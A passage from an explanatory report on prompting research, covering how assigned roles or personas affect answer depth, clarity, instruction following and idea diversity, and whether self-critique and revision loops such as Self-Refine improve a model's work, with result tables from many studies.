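| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | +0.60 | −0.07 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

All four judges found similar improvements in procedure. They also agreed that depth rose, although for Claude Opus 4.8 the rise was close to zero. They disagreed about whether the role made answers more correct or more consistent, so the apparent gains on those two qualities in the main results may reflect the judge's preferences. The size of the gain in depth is also uncertain, because on these 200 pairs the original judge found about a third of the gain it had found for the same model on the full set.

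Three people also scored 100 pairs with the same checklists. They weren't told which prompt produced each answer, though an opening such as "As an analyst" could reveal it. Their agreement with the judge was between 0.60 and 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as their agreement with one another (0.62). They agreed with the judge most on depth, procedure and correctness, and less on non-fabrication, because people differ over how much support a claim needs. So the judge applies the checklists much as a person would, but Ji and colleagues don't report whether people would prefer the answers with a role.

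Answer length could also bias the comparison, since roles made answers longer and LLM judges can mistake length for quality. Ji and colleagues tested this on the Qwen models, whose answers grew the most. They first compared only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other. They then used all the pairs and statistically estimated the role's effect at equal length.

| | All pairs | Similar length only | Adjusted for length |
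|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Procedure | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

After accounting for answer length, the gains in depth and procedure remained, at 30% to 48% of their original size, but the loss in non-fabrication did not. Answers with a role seem to contain more unsupported claims because they are longer, with no sign that their claims are less reliable line for line. But the role made the answers longer, and someone still has to check the extra claims.

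Length explains almost none of the fall in instruction following. Across about 33,000 checks, adding a role multiplied the odds of meeting a constraint by 0.124, or by 0.127 after adjusting for length. The raw success rates imply a smaller drop, with a ratio of around 0.29, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But this is still the firmest of Ji and colleagues' results, because the fall appeared in all eight models and a program did the checking, which rules out a judge's preferences as the cause.

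### Deeper but less clear

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, looked at a cost that Ji and colleagues didn't score, the loss of clarity. They wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered every question under four conditions:

- with no role
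- with a generic role, such as "You are an expert economist"
- with the one of 38 prepared role prompts whose text was most similar to the question
- with a prepared role that a second model, Gemini Flash, had picked from a shortlist of the most similar ones

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told which prompt had produced it. "Timeliness" here means correctness on points that change over time.

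| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Relevance | Timeliness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.693 | 4.749 | 3.952 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.626 | 4.728 | 3.957 | 4.373 |
| Most similar role | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.780 | 4.725 | 3.922 | 4.349 |
| Role picked by a model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.809 | 4.780 | 3.911 | 4.382 |

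Judging by the averages, roles hardly matter. The best and worst prompts are only 0.041 apart, and the difference between no role and the best role is not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the averaging method. The published averages aren't simple means of the six scores. With simple means, no role and the best role tie at 4.33.

Role instructions barely changed the average scores because gains in depth nearly offset losses in clarity. When a model picked the role, depth rose by 0.285 and clarity fell by 0.346. No role improved accuracy, which matches the exam results. Choosing the role more carefully helped a little but didn't restore clarity.

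The wording of the prompts may explain part of the tradeoff between depth and clarity. Xiao and colleagues wrote the 38 prepared roles to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so answers that followed them would be harder to read. The generic role, which had no such instructions, added less depth (0.185) and reduced clarity by about half as much (0.180). A one-line role therefore still makes answers less clear, but some of the loss comes from the way people elaborate on the role.

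### Advice and explanation

On the 850 questions that asked for advice, answers scored slightly higher on average with a role picked by a model (4.403) than without a role (4.376). In a typical question, someone described three days of chest pain that got worse on the stairs and asked whether to worry. On the 284 conceptual questions, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the plain prompt scored higher, and by a wider margin (4.435 to 4.319).

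Xiao and colleagues argue that a person asking for advice benefits from what experts add, such as warnings, possible risks and a clear course of action. Someone who wants to understand interest rates mostly needs a short explanation in plain words, and specialist terms and caveats get in the way. The results by subject fit this explanation. Roles did better in medicine (4.457 against 4.394) and psychology, where people often want guidance, and the plain prompt did better in the other four subjects. But because subject and type of question overlap, we can't tell from these figures which matters more.

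The loss on conceptual questions (0.116) was about four times the gain on advice (0.027). At those rates, adding a role instruction to every question would raise the average only if more than about 81% of the questions were requests for advice. In this test, 75% were. For a chatbot with a different mix of users, the average could rise or fall, but the change would always be small.

These results come from one small, older model, one judge and invented questions, and the judge may favor professional vocabulary. The benefit for medical advice looks especially uncertain. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Generating Physical Exercise Rehabilitation Programs*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four older models for exercise programs for conditions such as back pain and knee arthritis. They asked each model 123 questions with no added prompt, with an "identity prompt" that assigned a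 role, and with a prompt to reason step by step. They scored the 1,476 answers with DISCERN, a 16-question instrument for judging health information, with total scores from 16 to 80.

The identity prompt scored about 2 points lower than no added prompt. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model playing a clinician leaves out basic information, as doctors do when they assume a patient already knows it. These omissions lower the score because DISCERN rewards completeness. They also noticed that the identity prompt made exercise tips simpler and clearer but gave them less logical flow, nearly the reverse of what Xiao and colleagues found. Experts can be thorough or brief, and a role instruction doesn't determine which kind the model will imitate.

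The difference is small. Prompt type explained under 3% of the variation in scores, while the clinical scenario and its level of detail explained 23%. GPT-4o scored the answers for the prompt comparison. The five doctors and therapists in the study rated only answers written without an added prompt, so their ratings provide no evidence about whether the role helped.

### When people rate the ideas

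Language models compared the quality of answers with and without a role in all of these studies, as they did for PRISM's gains on writing tasks. But people rated the ideas in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Teams of three or six copies of a model proposed solutions to problems such as plastic waste and staff turnover, and five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from. The creativity score was the product of the two ratings. In one part of the study, GPT-4.1 teams had no personas, the same persona for every member, or different personas.

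| Team | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Different personas | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |
| Same persona | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |

Personas made ideas less novel and more useful, and overall creativity didn't change significantly. With roughly 480 ideas in each group, the shifts in novelty and usefulness are well beyond chance. Xiao and colleagues, who used human raters and measured different qualities, also found two opposing changes that left the overall score about the same. Personas might help a company that wants practical suggestions, but one that wants surprising ideas would do better without them. The ideas came from discussions between several copies of the model, so the effect on a single answer could differ. The format of the discussion also affected creativity much more than the personas did, with scores varying by 0.096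 between formats and by 0.011 between the three rows of the table.

### One role or many

Roles are more promising when someone needs many different ideas. Models tend to repeat themselves across conversations, and giving each conversation a different role can make the ideas more varied. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, then counted the different combinations.

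The people produced 208 combinations and GPT-4o without a role produced 89. With 99 personas of creative fitness entrepreneurs, the model's count rose to 164. With 99 ordinary personas picked at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it reached 208, matching the people. The entrepreneurs' lower count suggests that a role doesn't work by giving the model a person's talent. Deng and colleagues argue that a persona only gives the model a different starting point, and that famous innovators give it similar ones. In a repeat with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary personas still led, but by a smaller margin.

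Within a single session, however, an ordinary persona made the ideas less varied. Each new idea added an average of 0.875 new categories, down from 1.023 without a persona, presumably because the persona stays in the prompt and steers every idea toward the same concerns. A user who sets one role and asks for ten ideas may therefore get a narrower list than with no role. Deng and colleagues counted categories and didn't rate quality, so the extra variety could include bad ideas.

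Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, also attribute the benefit to variety within a set of personas rather than to the use of a persona alone. They used the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a tin can. In their most successful method, a model repeatedly rewrites personas, and those that lie far from all the others in a numerical map of meaning are kept. Compared with the task alone, the resulting set raised the diversity of the answers by 78.8%, their originality by 26.1% and an overall creativity score by 13.9%, while 98.5% of the answers remained valid. An LLM judge gave the ratings.

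Variety in a model's ideas can carry over to what people write with its help. In an earlier experiment, writers who received plot ideas from GPT-4 wrote more creative stories, but the stories resembled one another. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the experiment with 300 plots from ten personas. The resulting stories were as diverse as those written without a model's help.

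On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, and plots from the same persona averaged 87.4. Plots from the original experiment's plain prompt scored 91.0, but that figure isn't a fair baseline. Wan and Kalman ran the plain prompt 30 separate times on GPT-4, whereas each persona wrote its plots as a single list on GPT-4o. A model writing a list has its earlier plots in context and can avoid repeating them, so the list format, rather than the personas, may explain some of the lower similarity.

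### When a role is worth its cost

A role makes most sense when the user wants detailed advice or a complete working document, doesn't need a strict format and can check the specifics. For example, a lawyer drafting a checklist for a client meeting can strike out an invented statistic and won't mind if the checklist runs to 320 words instead of 300. With the Qwen models or GPT-5.4, the role would probably make the checklist more thorough. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results of Ji and colleagues give no reason to add one.

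A role is a poor choice when software will read the output. If a program rejects every answer that breaks a constraint and retries, the largest Qwen would need about 1.8 attempts per accepted answer with a role and 1.2 without, assuming that retrying doesn't change the chance of success. A role is also a poor choice for short explanations for beginners, where clarity matters most. For a long list of ideas, running many sessions with different, ordinary personas makes more sense than looking for one ideal expert.

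Users who want depth could also ask for it directly, for example by telling the model to cover trade-offs, exceptions and common mistakes. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues compared a role with such a request. Their results show that adding a role to a plain prompt often gives a deeper answer, but not that a role is the best way to get one. A direct request might produce the same detail with less jargon, or it might break just as many word limits.

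## Does a model improve its work when told to critique and revise it?

A self-critique loop usually improves a draft only when it gives the model information it lacked the first time. A model that has only the task and its own draft tends to produce a revision of about the same quality, and often a slightly worse one on reasoning problems. However, many models can fix most omissions once someone points them out. Early studies reported much larger benefits, partly because their loops included help that was easy to overlook.

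### The Self-Refine algorithm

The best-known loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model, M, does all the work without extra training, using separate prompts for drafting, feedback and rewriting. Given a task x, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a first draft: y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x).
2. The model comments on the current draft: fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ).
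3. If the comments include a signal to stop, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in these experiments), yₜ is the final output.
4. Otherwise, the model rewrites the draft with all the earlier drafts and comments in view: yₜ₊₁ = M(rewriting prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ). The loop returns to step 2.

The feedback prompt includes example comments that point to a particular passage and propose a specific change. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback was that this was slow, with a suggestion to use the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the rewrite then used.

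Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, but the gains varied enormously. These are the scores for GPT-4:

| Task | One draft | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | 4.4 | 61.3 |
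| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving math word problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The scores measure different things. In the conversation task, the two scores add up to 100, so they appear to be the share of head-to-head comparisons each version won. A gain of 49.2 points therefore means the revised reply won about three out of four comparisons. In mathematics, the score is the share of problems solved. The loop was evidently good at producing text that a judge preferred, but a preferred reply isn't necessarily more accurate. GPT-4 did part of the scoring in place of human raters.

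Madaan and colleagues attribute the poor result in math to the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

They also tested whether the model needed feedback or could improve by rewriting alone. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For acronyms, though, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with one draft, 48.0 after rewriting without feedback and 56.4 with the full loop, so rewriting alone produced nearly half of the gain. Most of the benefit also came early. When the task was to make code faster, the first round raised the average score from 22.0 to 27.0, and each of the next two added less than a point.

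### When the answer key stops the loop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a different kind of hidden help in earlier studies of reasoning, which had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as the model got it right. The model could therefore fix a wrong answer but could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds, with and without this stopping rule.

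| Model and questions | First answer | Answer key ends the loop | No answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, combining facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, combining facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

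Without the answer key, every gain became a loss. Some of the gains made with the key may not have required any reasoning. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had guessed at random among the untried options whenever the key showed it was wrong, it would on average have corrected a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second. That would have added 12.1 points, compared with the actual gain of 13.9.

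How much accuracy fell depended on the model and on the wording of the feedback prompt. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems" with its answer, which implies that there are some. With three more neutral prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost only 0.5 to 3 points after two rounds, and with samples of 200 questions, a difference of a point or two could be chance. Llama-2 lost 20.5 to 31.5 points with the same prompts. None of these unaided loops raised accuracy, but how much such loops lower it is less certain.

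### A better first prompt

Even on a writing task, the loop's advantage can come from its instructions. In the *Self-Refine* task with 20 to 30 required concepts, the drafting prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt did, through a question about which concepts were missing. The loop therefore gave the model a clearer description of the task as well as a second attempt.

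Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, measuring the share of concepts that appeared in the text. With the original prompt, the score rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after the loop. They then added a sentence to the drafting prompt telling the model to write a reasonable paragraph that included "ALL" of the concepts, and the first drafts scored 81.8%. When they ran the loop on these better drafts, the score fell to 75.1%, and the loop needed seven calls to the model instead of one.

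This result matters for everyday use because people often discover what they want while reading a draft. If they then ask for a critique that covers sources, counterarguments and length, and the rewrite is better, the critique may not be the reason. Including those three requirements in the first request might have produced an equally good text.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar problems across the field. Studies of making text less toxic, for example, often hadn't asked for harmless text in the first place. Others let the model search the web while checking a draft but not while writing it. In research published up to May 2024, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables a model to correct itself on general tasks. They identified three situations in which correction can work:

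- Checking is much easier than producing the answer. A list of politicians born in New York is an example, because the model can check each name separately.
- The model receives reliable outside information, such as the result of running a program or a relevant page from a search.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise. Many of the successful projects used more than 100,000 training examples for this.

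Feedback is more reliable in each of these situations. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models can usually act on good feedback but have trouble producing it themselves. The first situation seldom covers a whole essay or piece of advice, but it may cover parts of one. For example, a model can check whether it has covered five requested topics much more easily than whether its argument is convincing.

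### RefineBench

Most of this research used questions with one right answer, but *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also included essays. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Nearly half of the problems are in mathematics and statistics, but 185 come from the humanities and social sciences and 142 from law, with essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam.

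Each problem has its own checklist, with 9.9 items on average, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human experts on 90% of a sample of items. The models had five turns, the first for a draft and the rest for revisions. In the unaided version, a model received its previous answer and could either revise it or stop. In the guided version, it also received the checklist items it had missed.

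| Model | First draft | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Unaided revision changed each model's pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, or about 18 problems out of 1,000, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points before rounding. Reasoning models from the big developers mostly gained a little, and most of the others stayed level or lost a little.

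A pass rate this strict could miss real progress, since an answer that improves from meeting seven of ten items to nine still fails. But the unaided loop didn't consistently raise the share of items met. That share fell from 72.5% to 71.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 44.8% to 34.5% for DeepSeek-R1, whose pass rate was nearly flat. GPT-5 did better on this measure, rising from 53.4% to 58.6%.

The model and the problem are the same in both versions, so any difference in results comes from the information the model was given. Claude Opus 4.1 could write an acceptable answer to nearly every problem, but on its own it passed only 20.8% of them because it didn't know what to change.

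Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without saying which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%. Of the 63-point gap between its unaided and guided scores, about 45 points came from receiving the criteria and only 19 from being told which ones it had failed. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern, scoring 4.6% unaided, 48.2% with the checklist and 69.7% when told which items it had missed. When models received only half of the items, they fixed most of those but still had trouble with the rest.

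These scores measure only whether the model did what the checklist asked, and a reader might still find an essay clumsy even if it scored 98.4%. Lee and colleagues created most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the solution. The judge then marks the revision against the same items.

In the test that gave models the whole checklist, Gemini rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in the first revision after it received the list. As in the concept-writing task, a single draft written with the list in the prompt might have done as well. The result supports Anthropic's advice to have a model check its work against stated criteria rather than just asking it to improve a draft. It gives less support for waiting until a separate revision to introduce those criteria.

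Law was a partial exception to the poor unaided results. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, or about 11 and 7 more passes out of 142. This may be because a bar exam essay rewards identifying many separate legal issues, and a model can add an issue it left out without having to find a mistake in its reasoning. Law also has the longest checklists, averaging 13.4 items. But GPT-5 revised poorly in law and well in mathematics and statistics, so the subject alone can't explain the gains. With 11 fields and many models, some unusually large gains would also appear by chance.

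Some evidence suggests that self-critique modestly improves short written answers. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models on the same questions in free-form and multiple-choice versions. On the free-form questions, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds, then leveled off or fell. Users therefore have little reason to run an unaided loop for five rounds.

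### New attempts for the same cost

Even if a loop beats a single draft, it may be a poor use of the extra computation. The usual alternative is to ask the same question several times independently and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this method with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's answers. With nine responses each, the debate answered 83.0% of school math problems correctly and the vote answered 88.2%.

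In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and revises its own draft, along with several other methods. The study used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two math tests. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model. Mirzaei counted all the text each method generated, including the critiques, and compared each method with a vote among sampled answers that totaled the same amount of text.

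No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where the model judged or rewrote its own work, it did worse than the vote, though the difference was statistically reliable in only ten. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a similar method that forced the model to reflect and retry scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. The compute measure slightly favors the loops because it leaves out the processing of old drafts and critiques fed back into the model. However, with 150 questions, the study could have missed a gain of a few points.

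Reflexion, a method from 2023, retries when the model marks its own answer wrong. It did well with the smallest model Mirzaei tested only because that model marked every answer correct, so it always stopped after one attempt and kept costs low. Someone comparing only accuracy and cost might have credited the reflection.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion about 216 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. Independent attempts solved more problems for the money than agents that worked through a problem over many steps. Dong and Shigida also proved that the most economical method is the one with the lowest log probability of failure per dollar. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p* and cost *c*, this quantity is

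log(1 − *p*) / *c*

Suppose a plain attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 20% of the time, while a loop costs 25 cents and succeeds 35% of the time. With a dollar, you could run ten plain attempts and have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or run four loops and have an 82% chance (1 − 0.65⁴). This assumes that a test can recognize a successful program.

Either method is harder to apply to an essay. No two essays are identical, so there is no most common answer to count, and no program can tell which one succeeds. A user could have the model write several drafts and choose the best, but the choice would depend on someone's judgment. When the smallest model in Mirzaei's study picked the best of its own eight answers, it scored 8 to 11 points lower than it did with vote counting, while the largest model scored only 1 to 2 points lower. For open-ended work, researchers still need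 to compare revising one draft several times with having a person or a capable judge choose among several drafts.

### Refining eight drafts before a vote

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, make the best recent case for unaided revision, which they combine with a vote. A model writes eight independent solutions to a math problem, then puts each through four rounds in which it continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes it and corrects it. The most common of the eight final answers wins, so if a revision spoils one solution, the other seven can outvote it.

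The study tested four open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of problems. The method beat a plain vote among eight answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set, tied in one and lost in one. Its largest gain was with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, from 29.4% to 58.0%. A stronger model that specializes in mathematics gained less on the same problems, from 79.0% to 81.6%.

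Generating eight solutions and putting each through four three-step rounds takes 104 calls to the model, while the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods don't use equal computation, but argue that extra samples soon become repetitive. On one set of competition problems, 32 samples contained only about 2.5 different lines of reasoning on average. That is a good reason to doubt that a much larger vote would close the whole gap, but only a vote with the same amount of computation would show how much of it remains. Their results don't contradict Mirzaei's, because a method can raise accuracy without improving it enough to justify the extra computation.

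It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the critique. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique step but kept the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6% on MATH500, so the critique accounted for only 2.4 of the nearly 29 points gained. Rewriting alone may have helped so much because many first attempts were unfinished or in the wrong format. The critique made more difference on AMC, a smaller set of competition problems, where it added 5 points for the same model.

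Another approach is to have the model restate the task before revising its answer. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models list each problem's variables, constraints and goals, then use the list to write a new solution. They tested the method on number puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy after one round.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Restating the task |
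|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

These results again show no general benefit from Self-Refine, even for two models that reason before answering. The method of Wan and colleagues helped all four models, so a second attempt can help even without outside information. But the method may work mainly because the restatement is a better prompt than the original question. Testing this would require asking for the restatement before the first answer.

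### Loops with an outside check

Revision is much more reliable when the loop can test the result. A coding model, for example, can run its program and use the error messages to fix it until the tests pass. For mathematical proofs, the loop can use a proof assistant, which is software that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. These checks show that something is wrong and often where, and they also prevent the loop from replacing a working result with a broken one.

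*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that almost every new system it covers bases its critique on an outside signal, such as running code, retrieving documents or using a solver. Papers on models that correct their work without such help have become rare. Literary translation has no such outside check, and the survey reports that revision there improves mainly fluency, style and terminology.

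The results of a revision loop are only as reliable as the check it uses. If a set of tests never includes an empty file, a program that crashes on empty files can pass, and the more attempts the model makes, the more likely it is to produce such a program. A proof assistant rejects invalid proofs, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant.

Some agents can look for their own evidence. *AREX-2* (2026) describes an agent trained on long tasks that require reflection, then tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require extensive web research. The agent's accuracy rose as it had more turns to search, reassess and revise, even though nothing told it whether its answers were right. This isn't unaided self-correction as defined here, because the agent could gather new evidence between drafts. But it shows that a loop can help without feedback on correctness,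 provided that the model has been trained for it and can search for evidence.

### Newer models

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, including the more recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong answer, it tried again with no feedback, its own feedback or feedback from another model. The table shows the average gain over the first attempt, in percentage points.

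| Problems | No feedback | Own feedback | Best outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Programming contests | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Language puzzles | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| Visual pattern puzzles | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

The gains in the first two columns are large, but a program checked every attempt and ended the loop when the answer was right, which is the same help that Huang and colleagues removed. Compared with repeated attempts without feedback, the model's own feedback added only 1.5 to 6 points, while the best outside feedback added 10 to 17. The outside figure is somewhat inflated because Cupiał and colleagues picked the most successful teacher for each model after seeing the results. The gain also depended more on the model receiving the feedback than on the one giving it, so even good feedback helps only a model that can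 use it.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The best models in RefineBench date from 2025, and the newer ones that Cupiał and colleagues tested are much smaller than the leading commercial models. Stronger models may be better at finding their own mistakes, but they may also catch more of them before showing the user a first draft. Anthropic's advice to delete verification requests from prompts for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work, is consistent with the second possibility. A new test would have to count the reasoning done before the first draft, and compare a revision with a first draft that was allowed the same total amount of reasoning.

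## What does a model change when it revises its own work?

When a model revises a text without outside help, it mostly moves the text toward what it would write anyway. It usually makes the wording smoother and more conventional, which readers often count as an improvement, but it corrects the content much less reliably. It tends to improve drafts that are weaker than its own work and can spoil those that are as good or better.

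A model revises a draft by writing the text out again, copying some passages and changing others. Its input includes the draft but doesn't mark the mistakes, and nothing prevents the model from changing parts that were already good.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

To improve an answer, a model has to find what is wrong, replace it with something better and leave the rest alone. For questions with one right answer, simple arithmetic gives the balance. Suppose a model first gets a share *a* of the questions right, then fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones:

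change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

To improve its accuracy through revision, a model that starts at 80% must fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, it must fix them at more than 19 times that rate. Revision therefore helps less as first drafts get better. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the answer key made revision look good because it prevented the model from spoiling right answers.

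Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured separately how well models find their errors and how well they fix them. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder problems from a school math test and collected the answers each model got wrong. In one task, the model had to say whether its solution was correct. In another, it had to check the solution and correct any errors. Li also had each model guess which step was wrong and then gave it that guess as a hint.

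| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed the error | Fixed it | Fixed it with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude labeled about 90% of its wrong solutions as correct, yet it fixed 29% of its wrong solutions when told to check them, presumably by solving the problem again and getting a different answer. GPT-3.5 identified most of its errors but fixed no more of them than Claude did. A model can evidently fix an error without being able to identify it, and can also identify an error without being able to fix it.

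Li ran these tests only on wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model rejects or spoils a right one. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100% at noticing errors. If the same request made GPT-3.5 spoil 14% of the 332 answers it had right, that would cancel out the 45 it fixed. Li concludes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. But DeepSeek had only 30 errors to fix, and the uncertainty range for its correction rate (6% to 35%) includes the rates of both other models. Li also writes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek did better with them.

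Models sometimes miss errors that they know enough to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the same false statement appears either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. One test asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. When the 3 came from the user, the model corrected it. When the 3 was in its own answer, it simply stopped there. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

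blind spot = 1 − (success rate with its own error / success rate with the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. In most of the ordinary instruction data he examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a change of course, such as "wait" or "however". Typical examples in two large collections of reasoning text contained 30 and 170 such words.

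Models fix planted errors more easily than their own natural ones. When Tsui showed models their natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many self-critique loops send the draft back in a new request, which may already avoid part of the blind spot models have for errors in their own output.

### People and models under the same rules

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared how models and ordinary people recruited online revise their answers. Each person or model answered a question, then saw the question and their answer again and could keep or change the answer. The first task was to guess the score, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews. The second was to match an answer to a math question with the reasoning behind it, for 709 questions with four options each. The third was to answer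 250 questions about the timing and order of events.

The table shows results before and after revision. Error is the average squared difference from the true score, so lower is better.

| | Film reviews, error | Math, accuracy | Events, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
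| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

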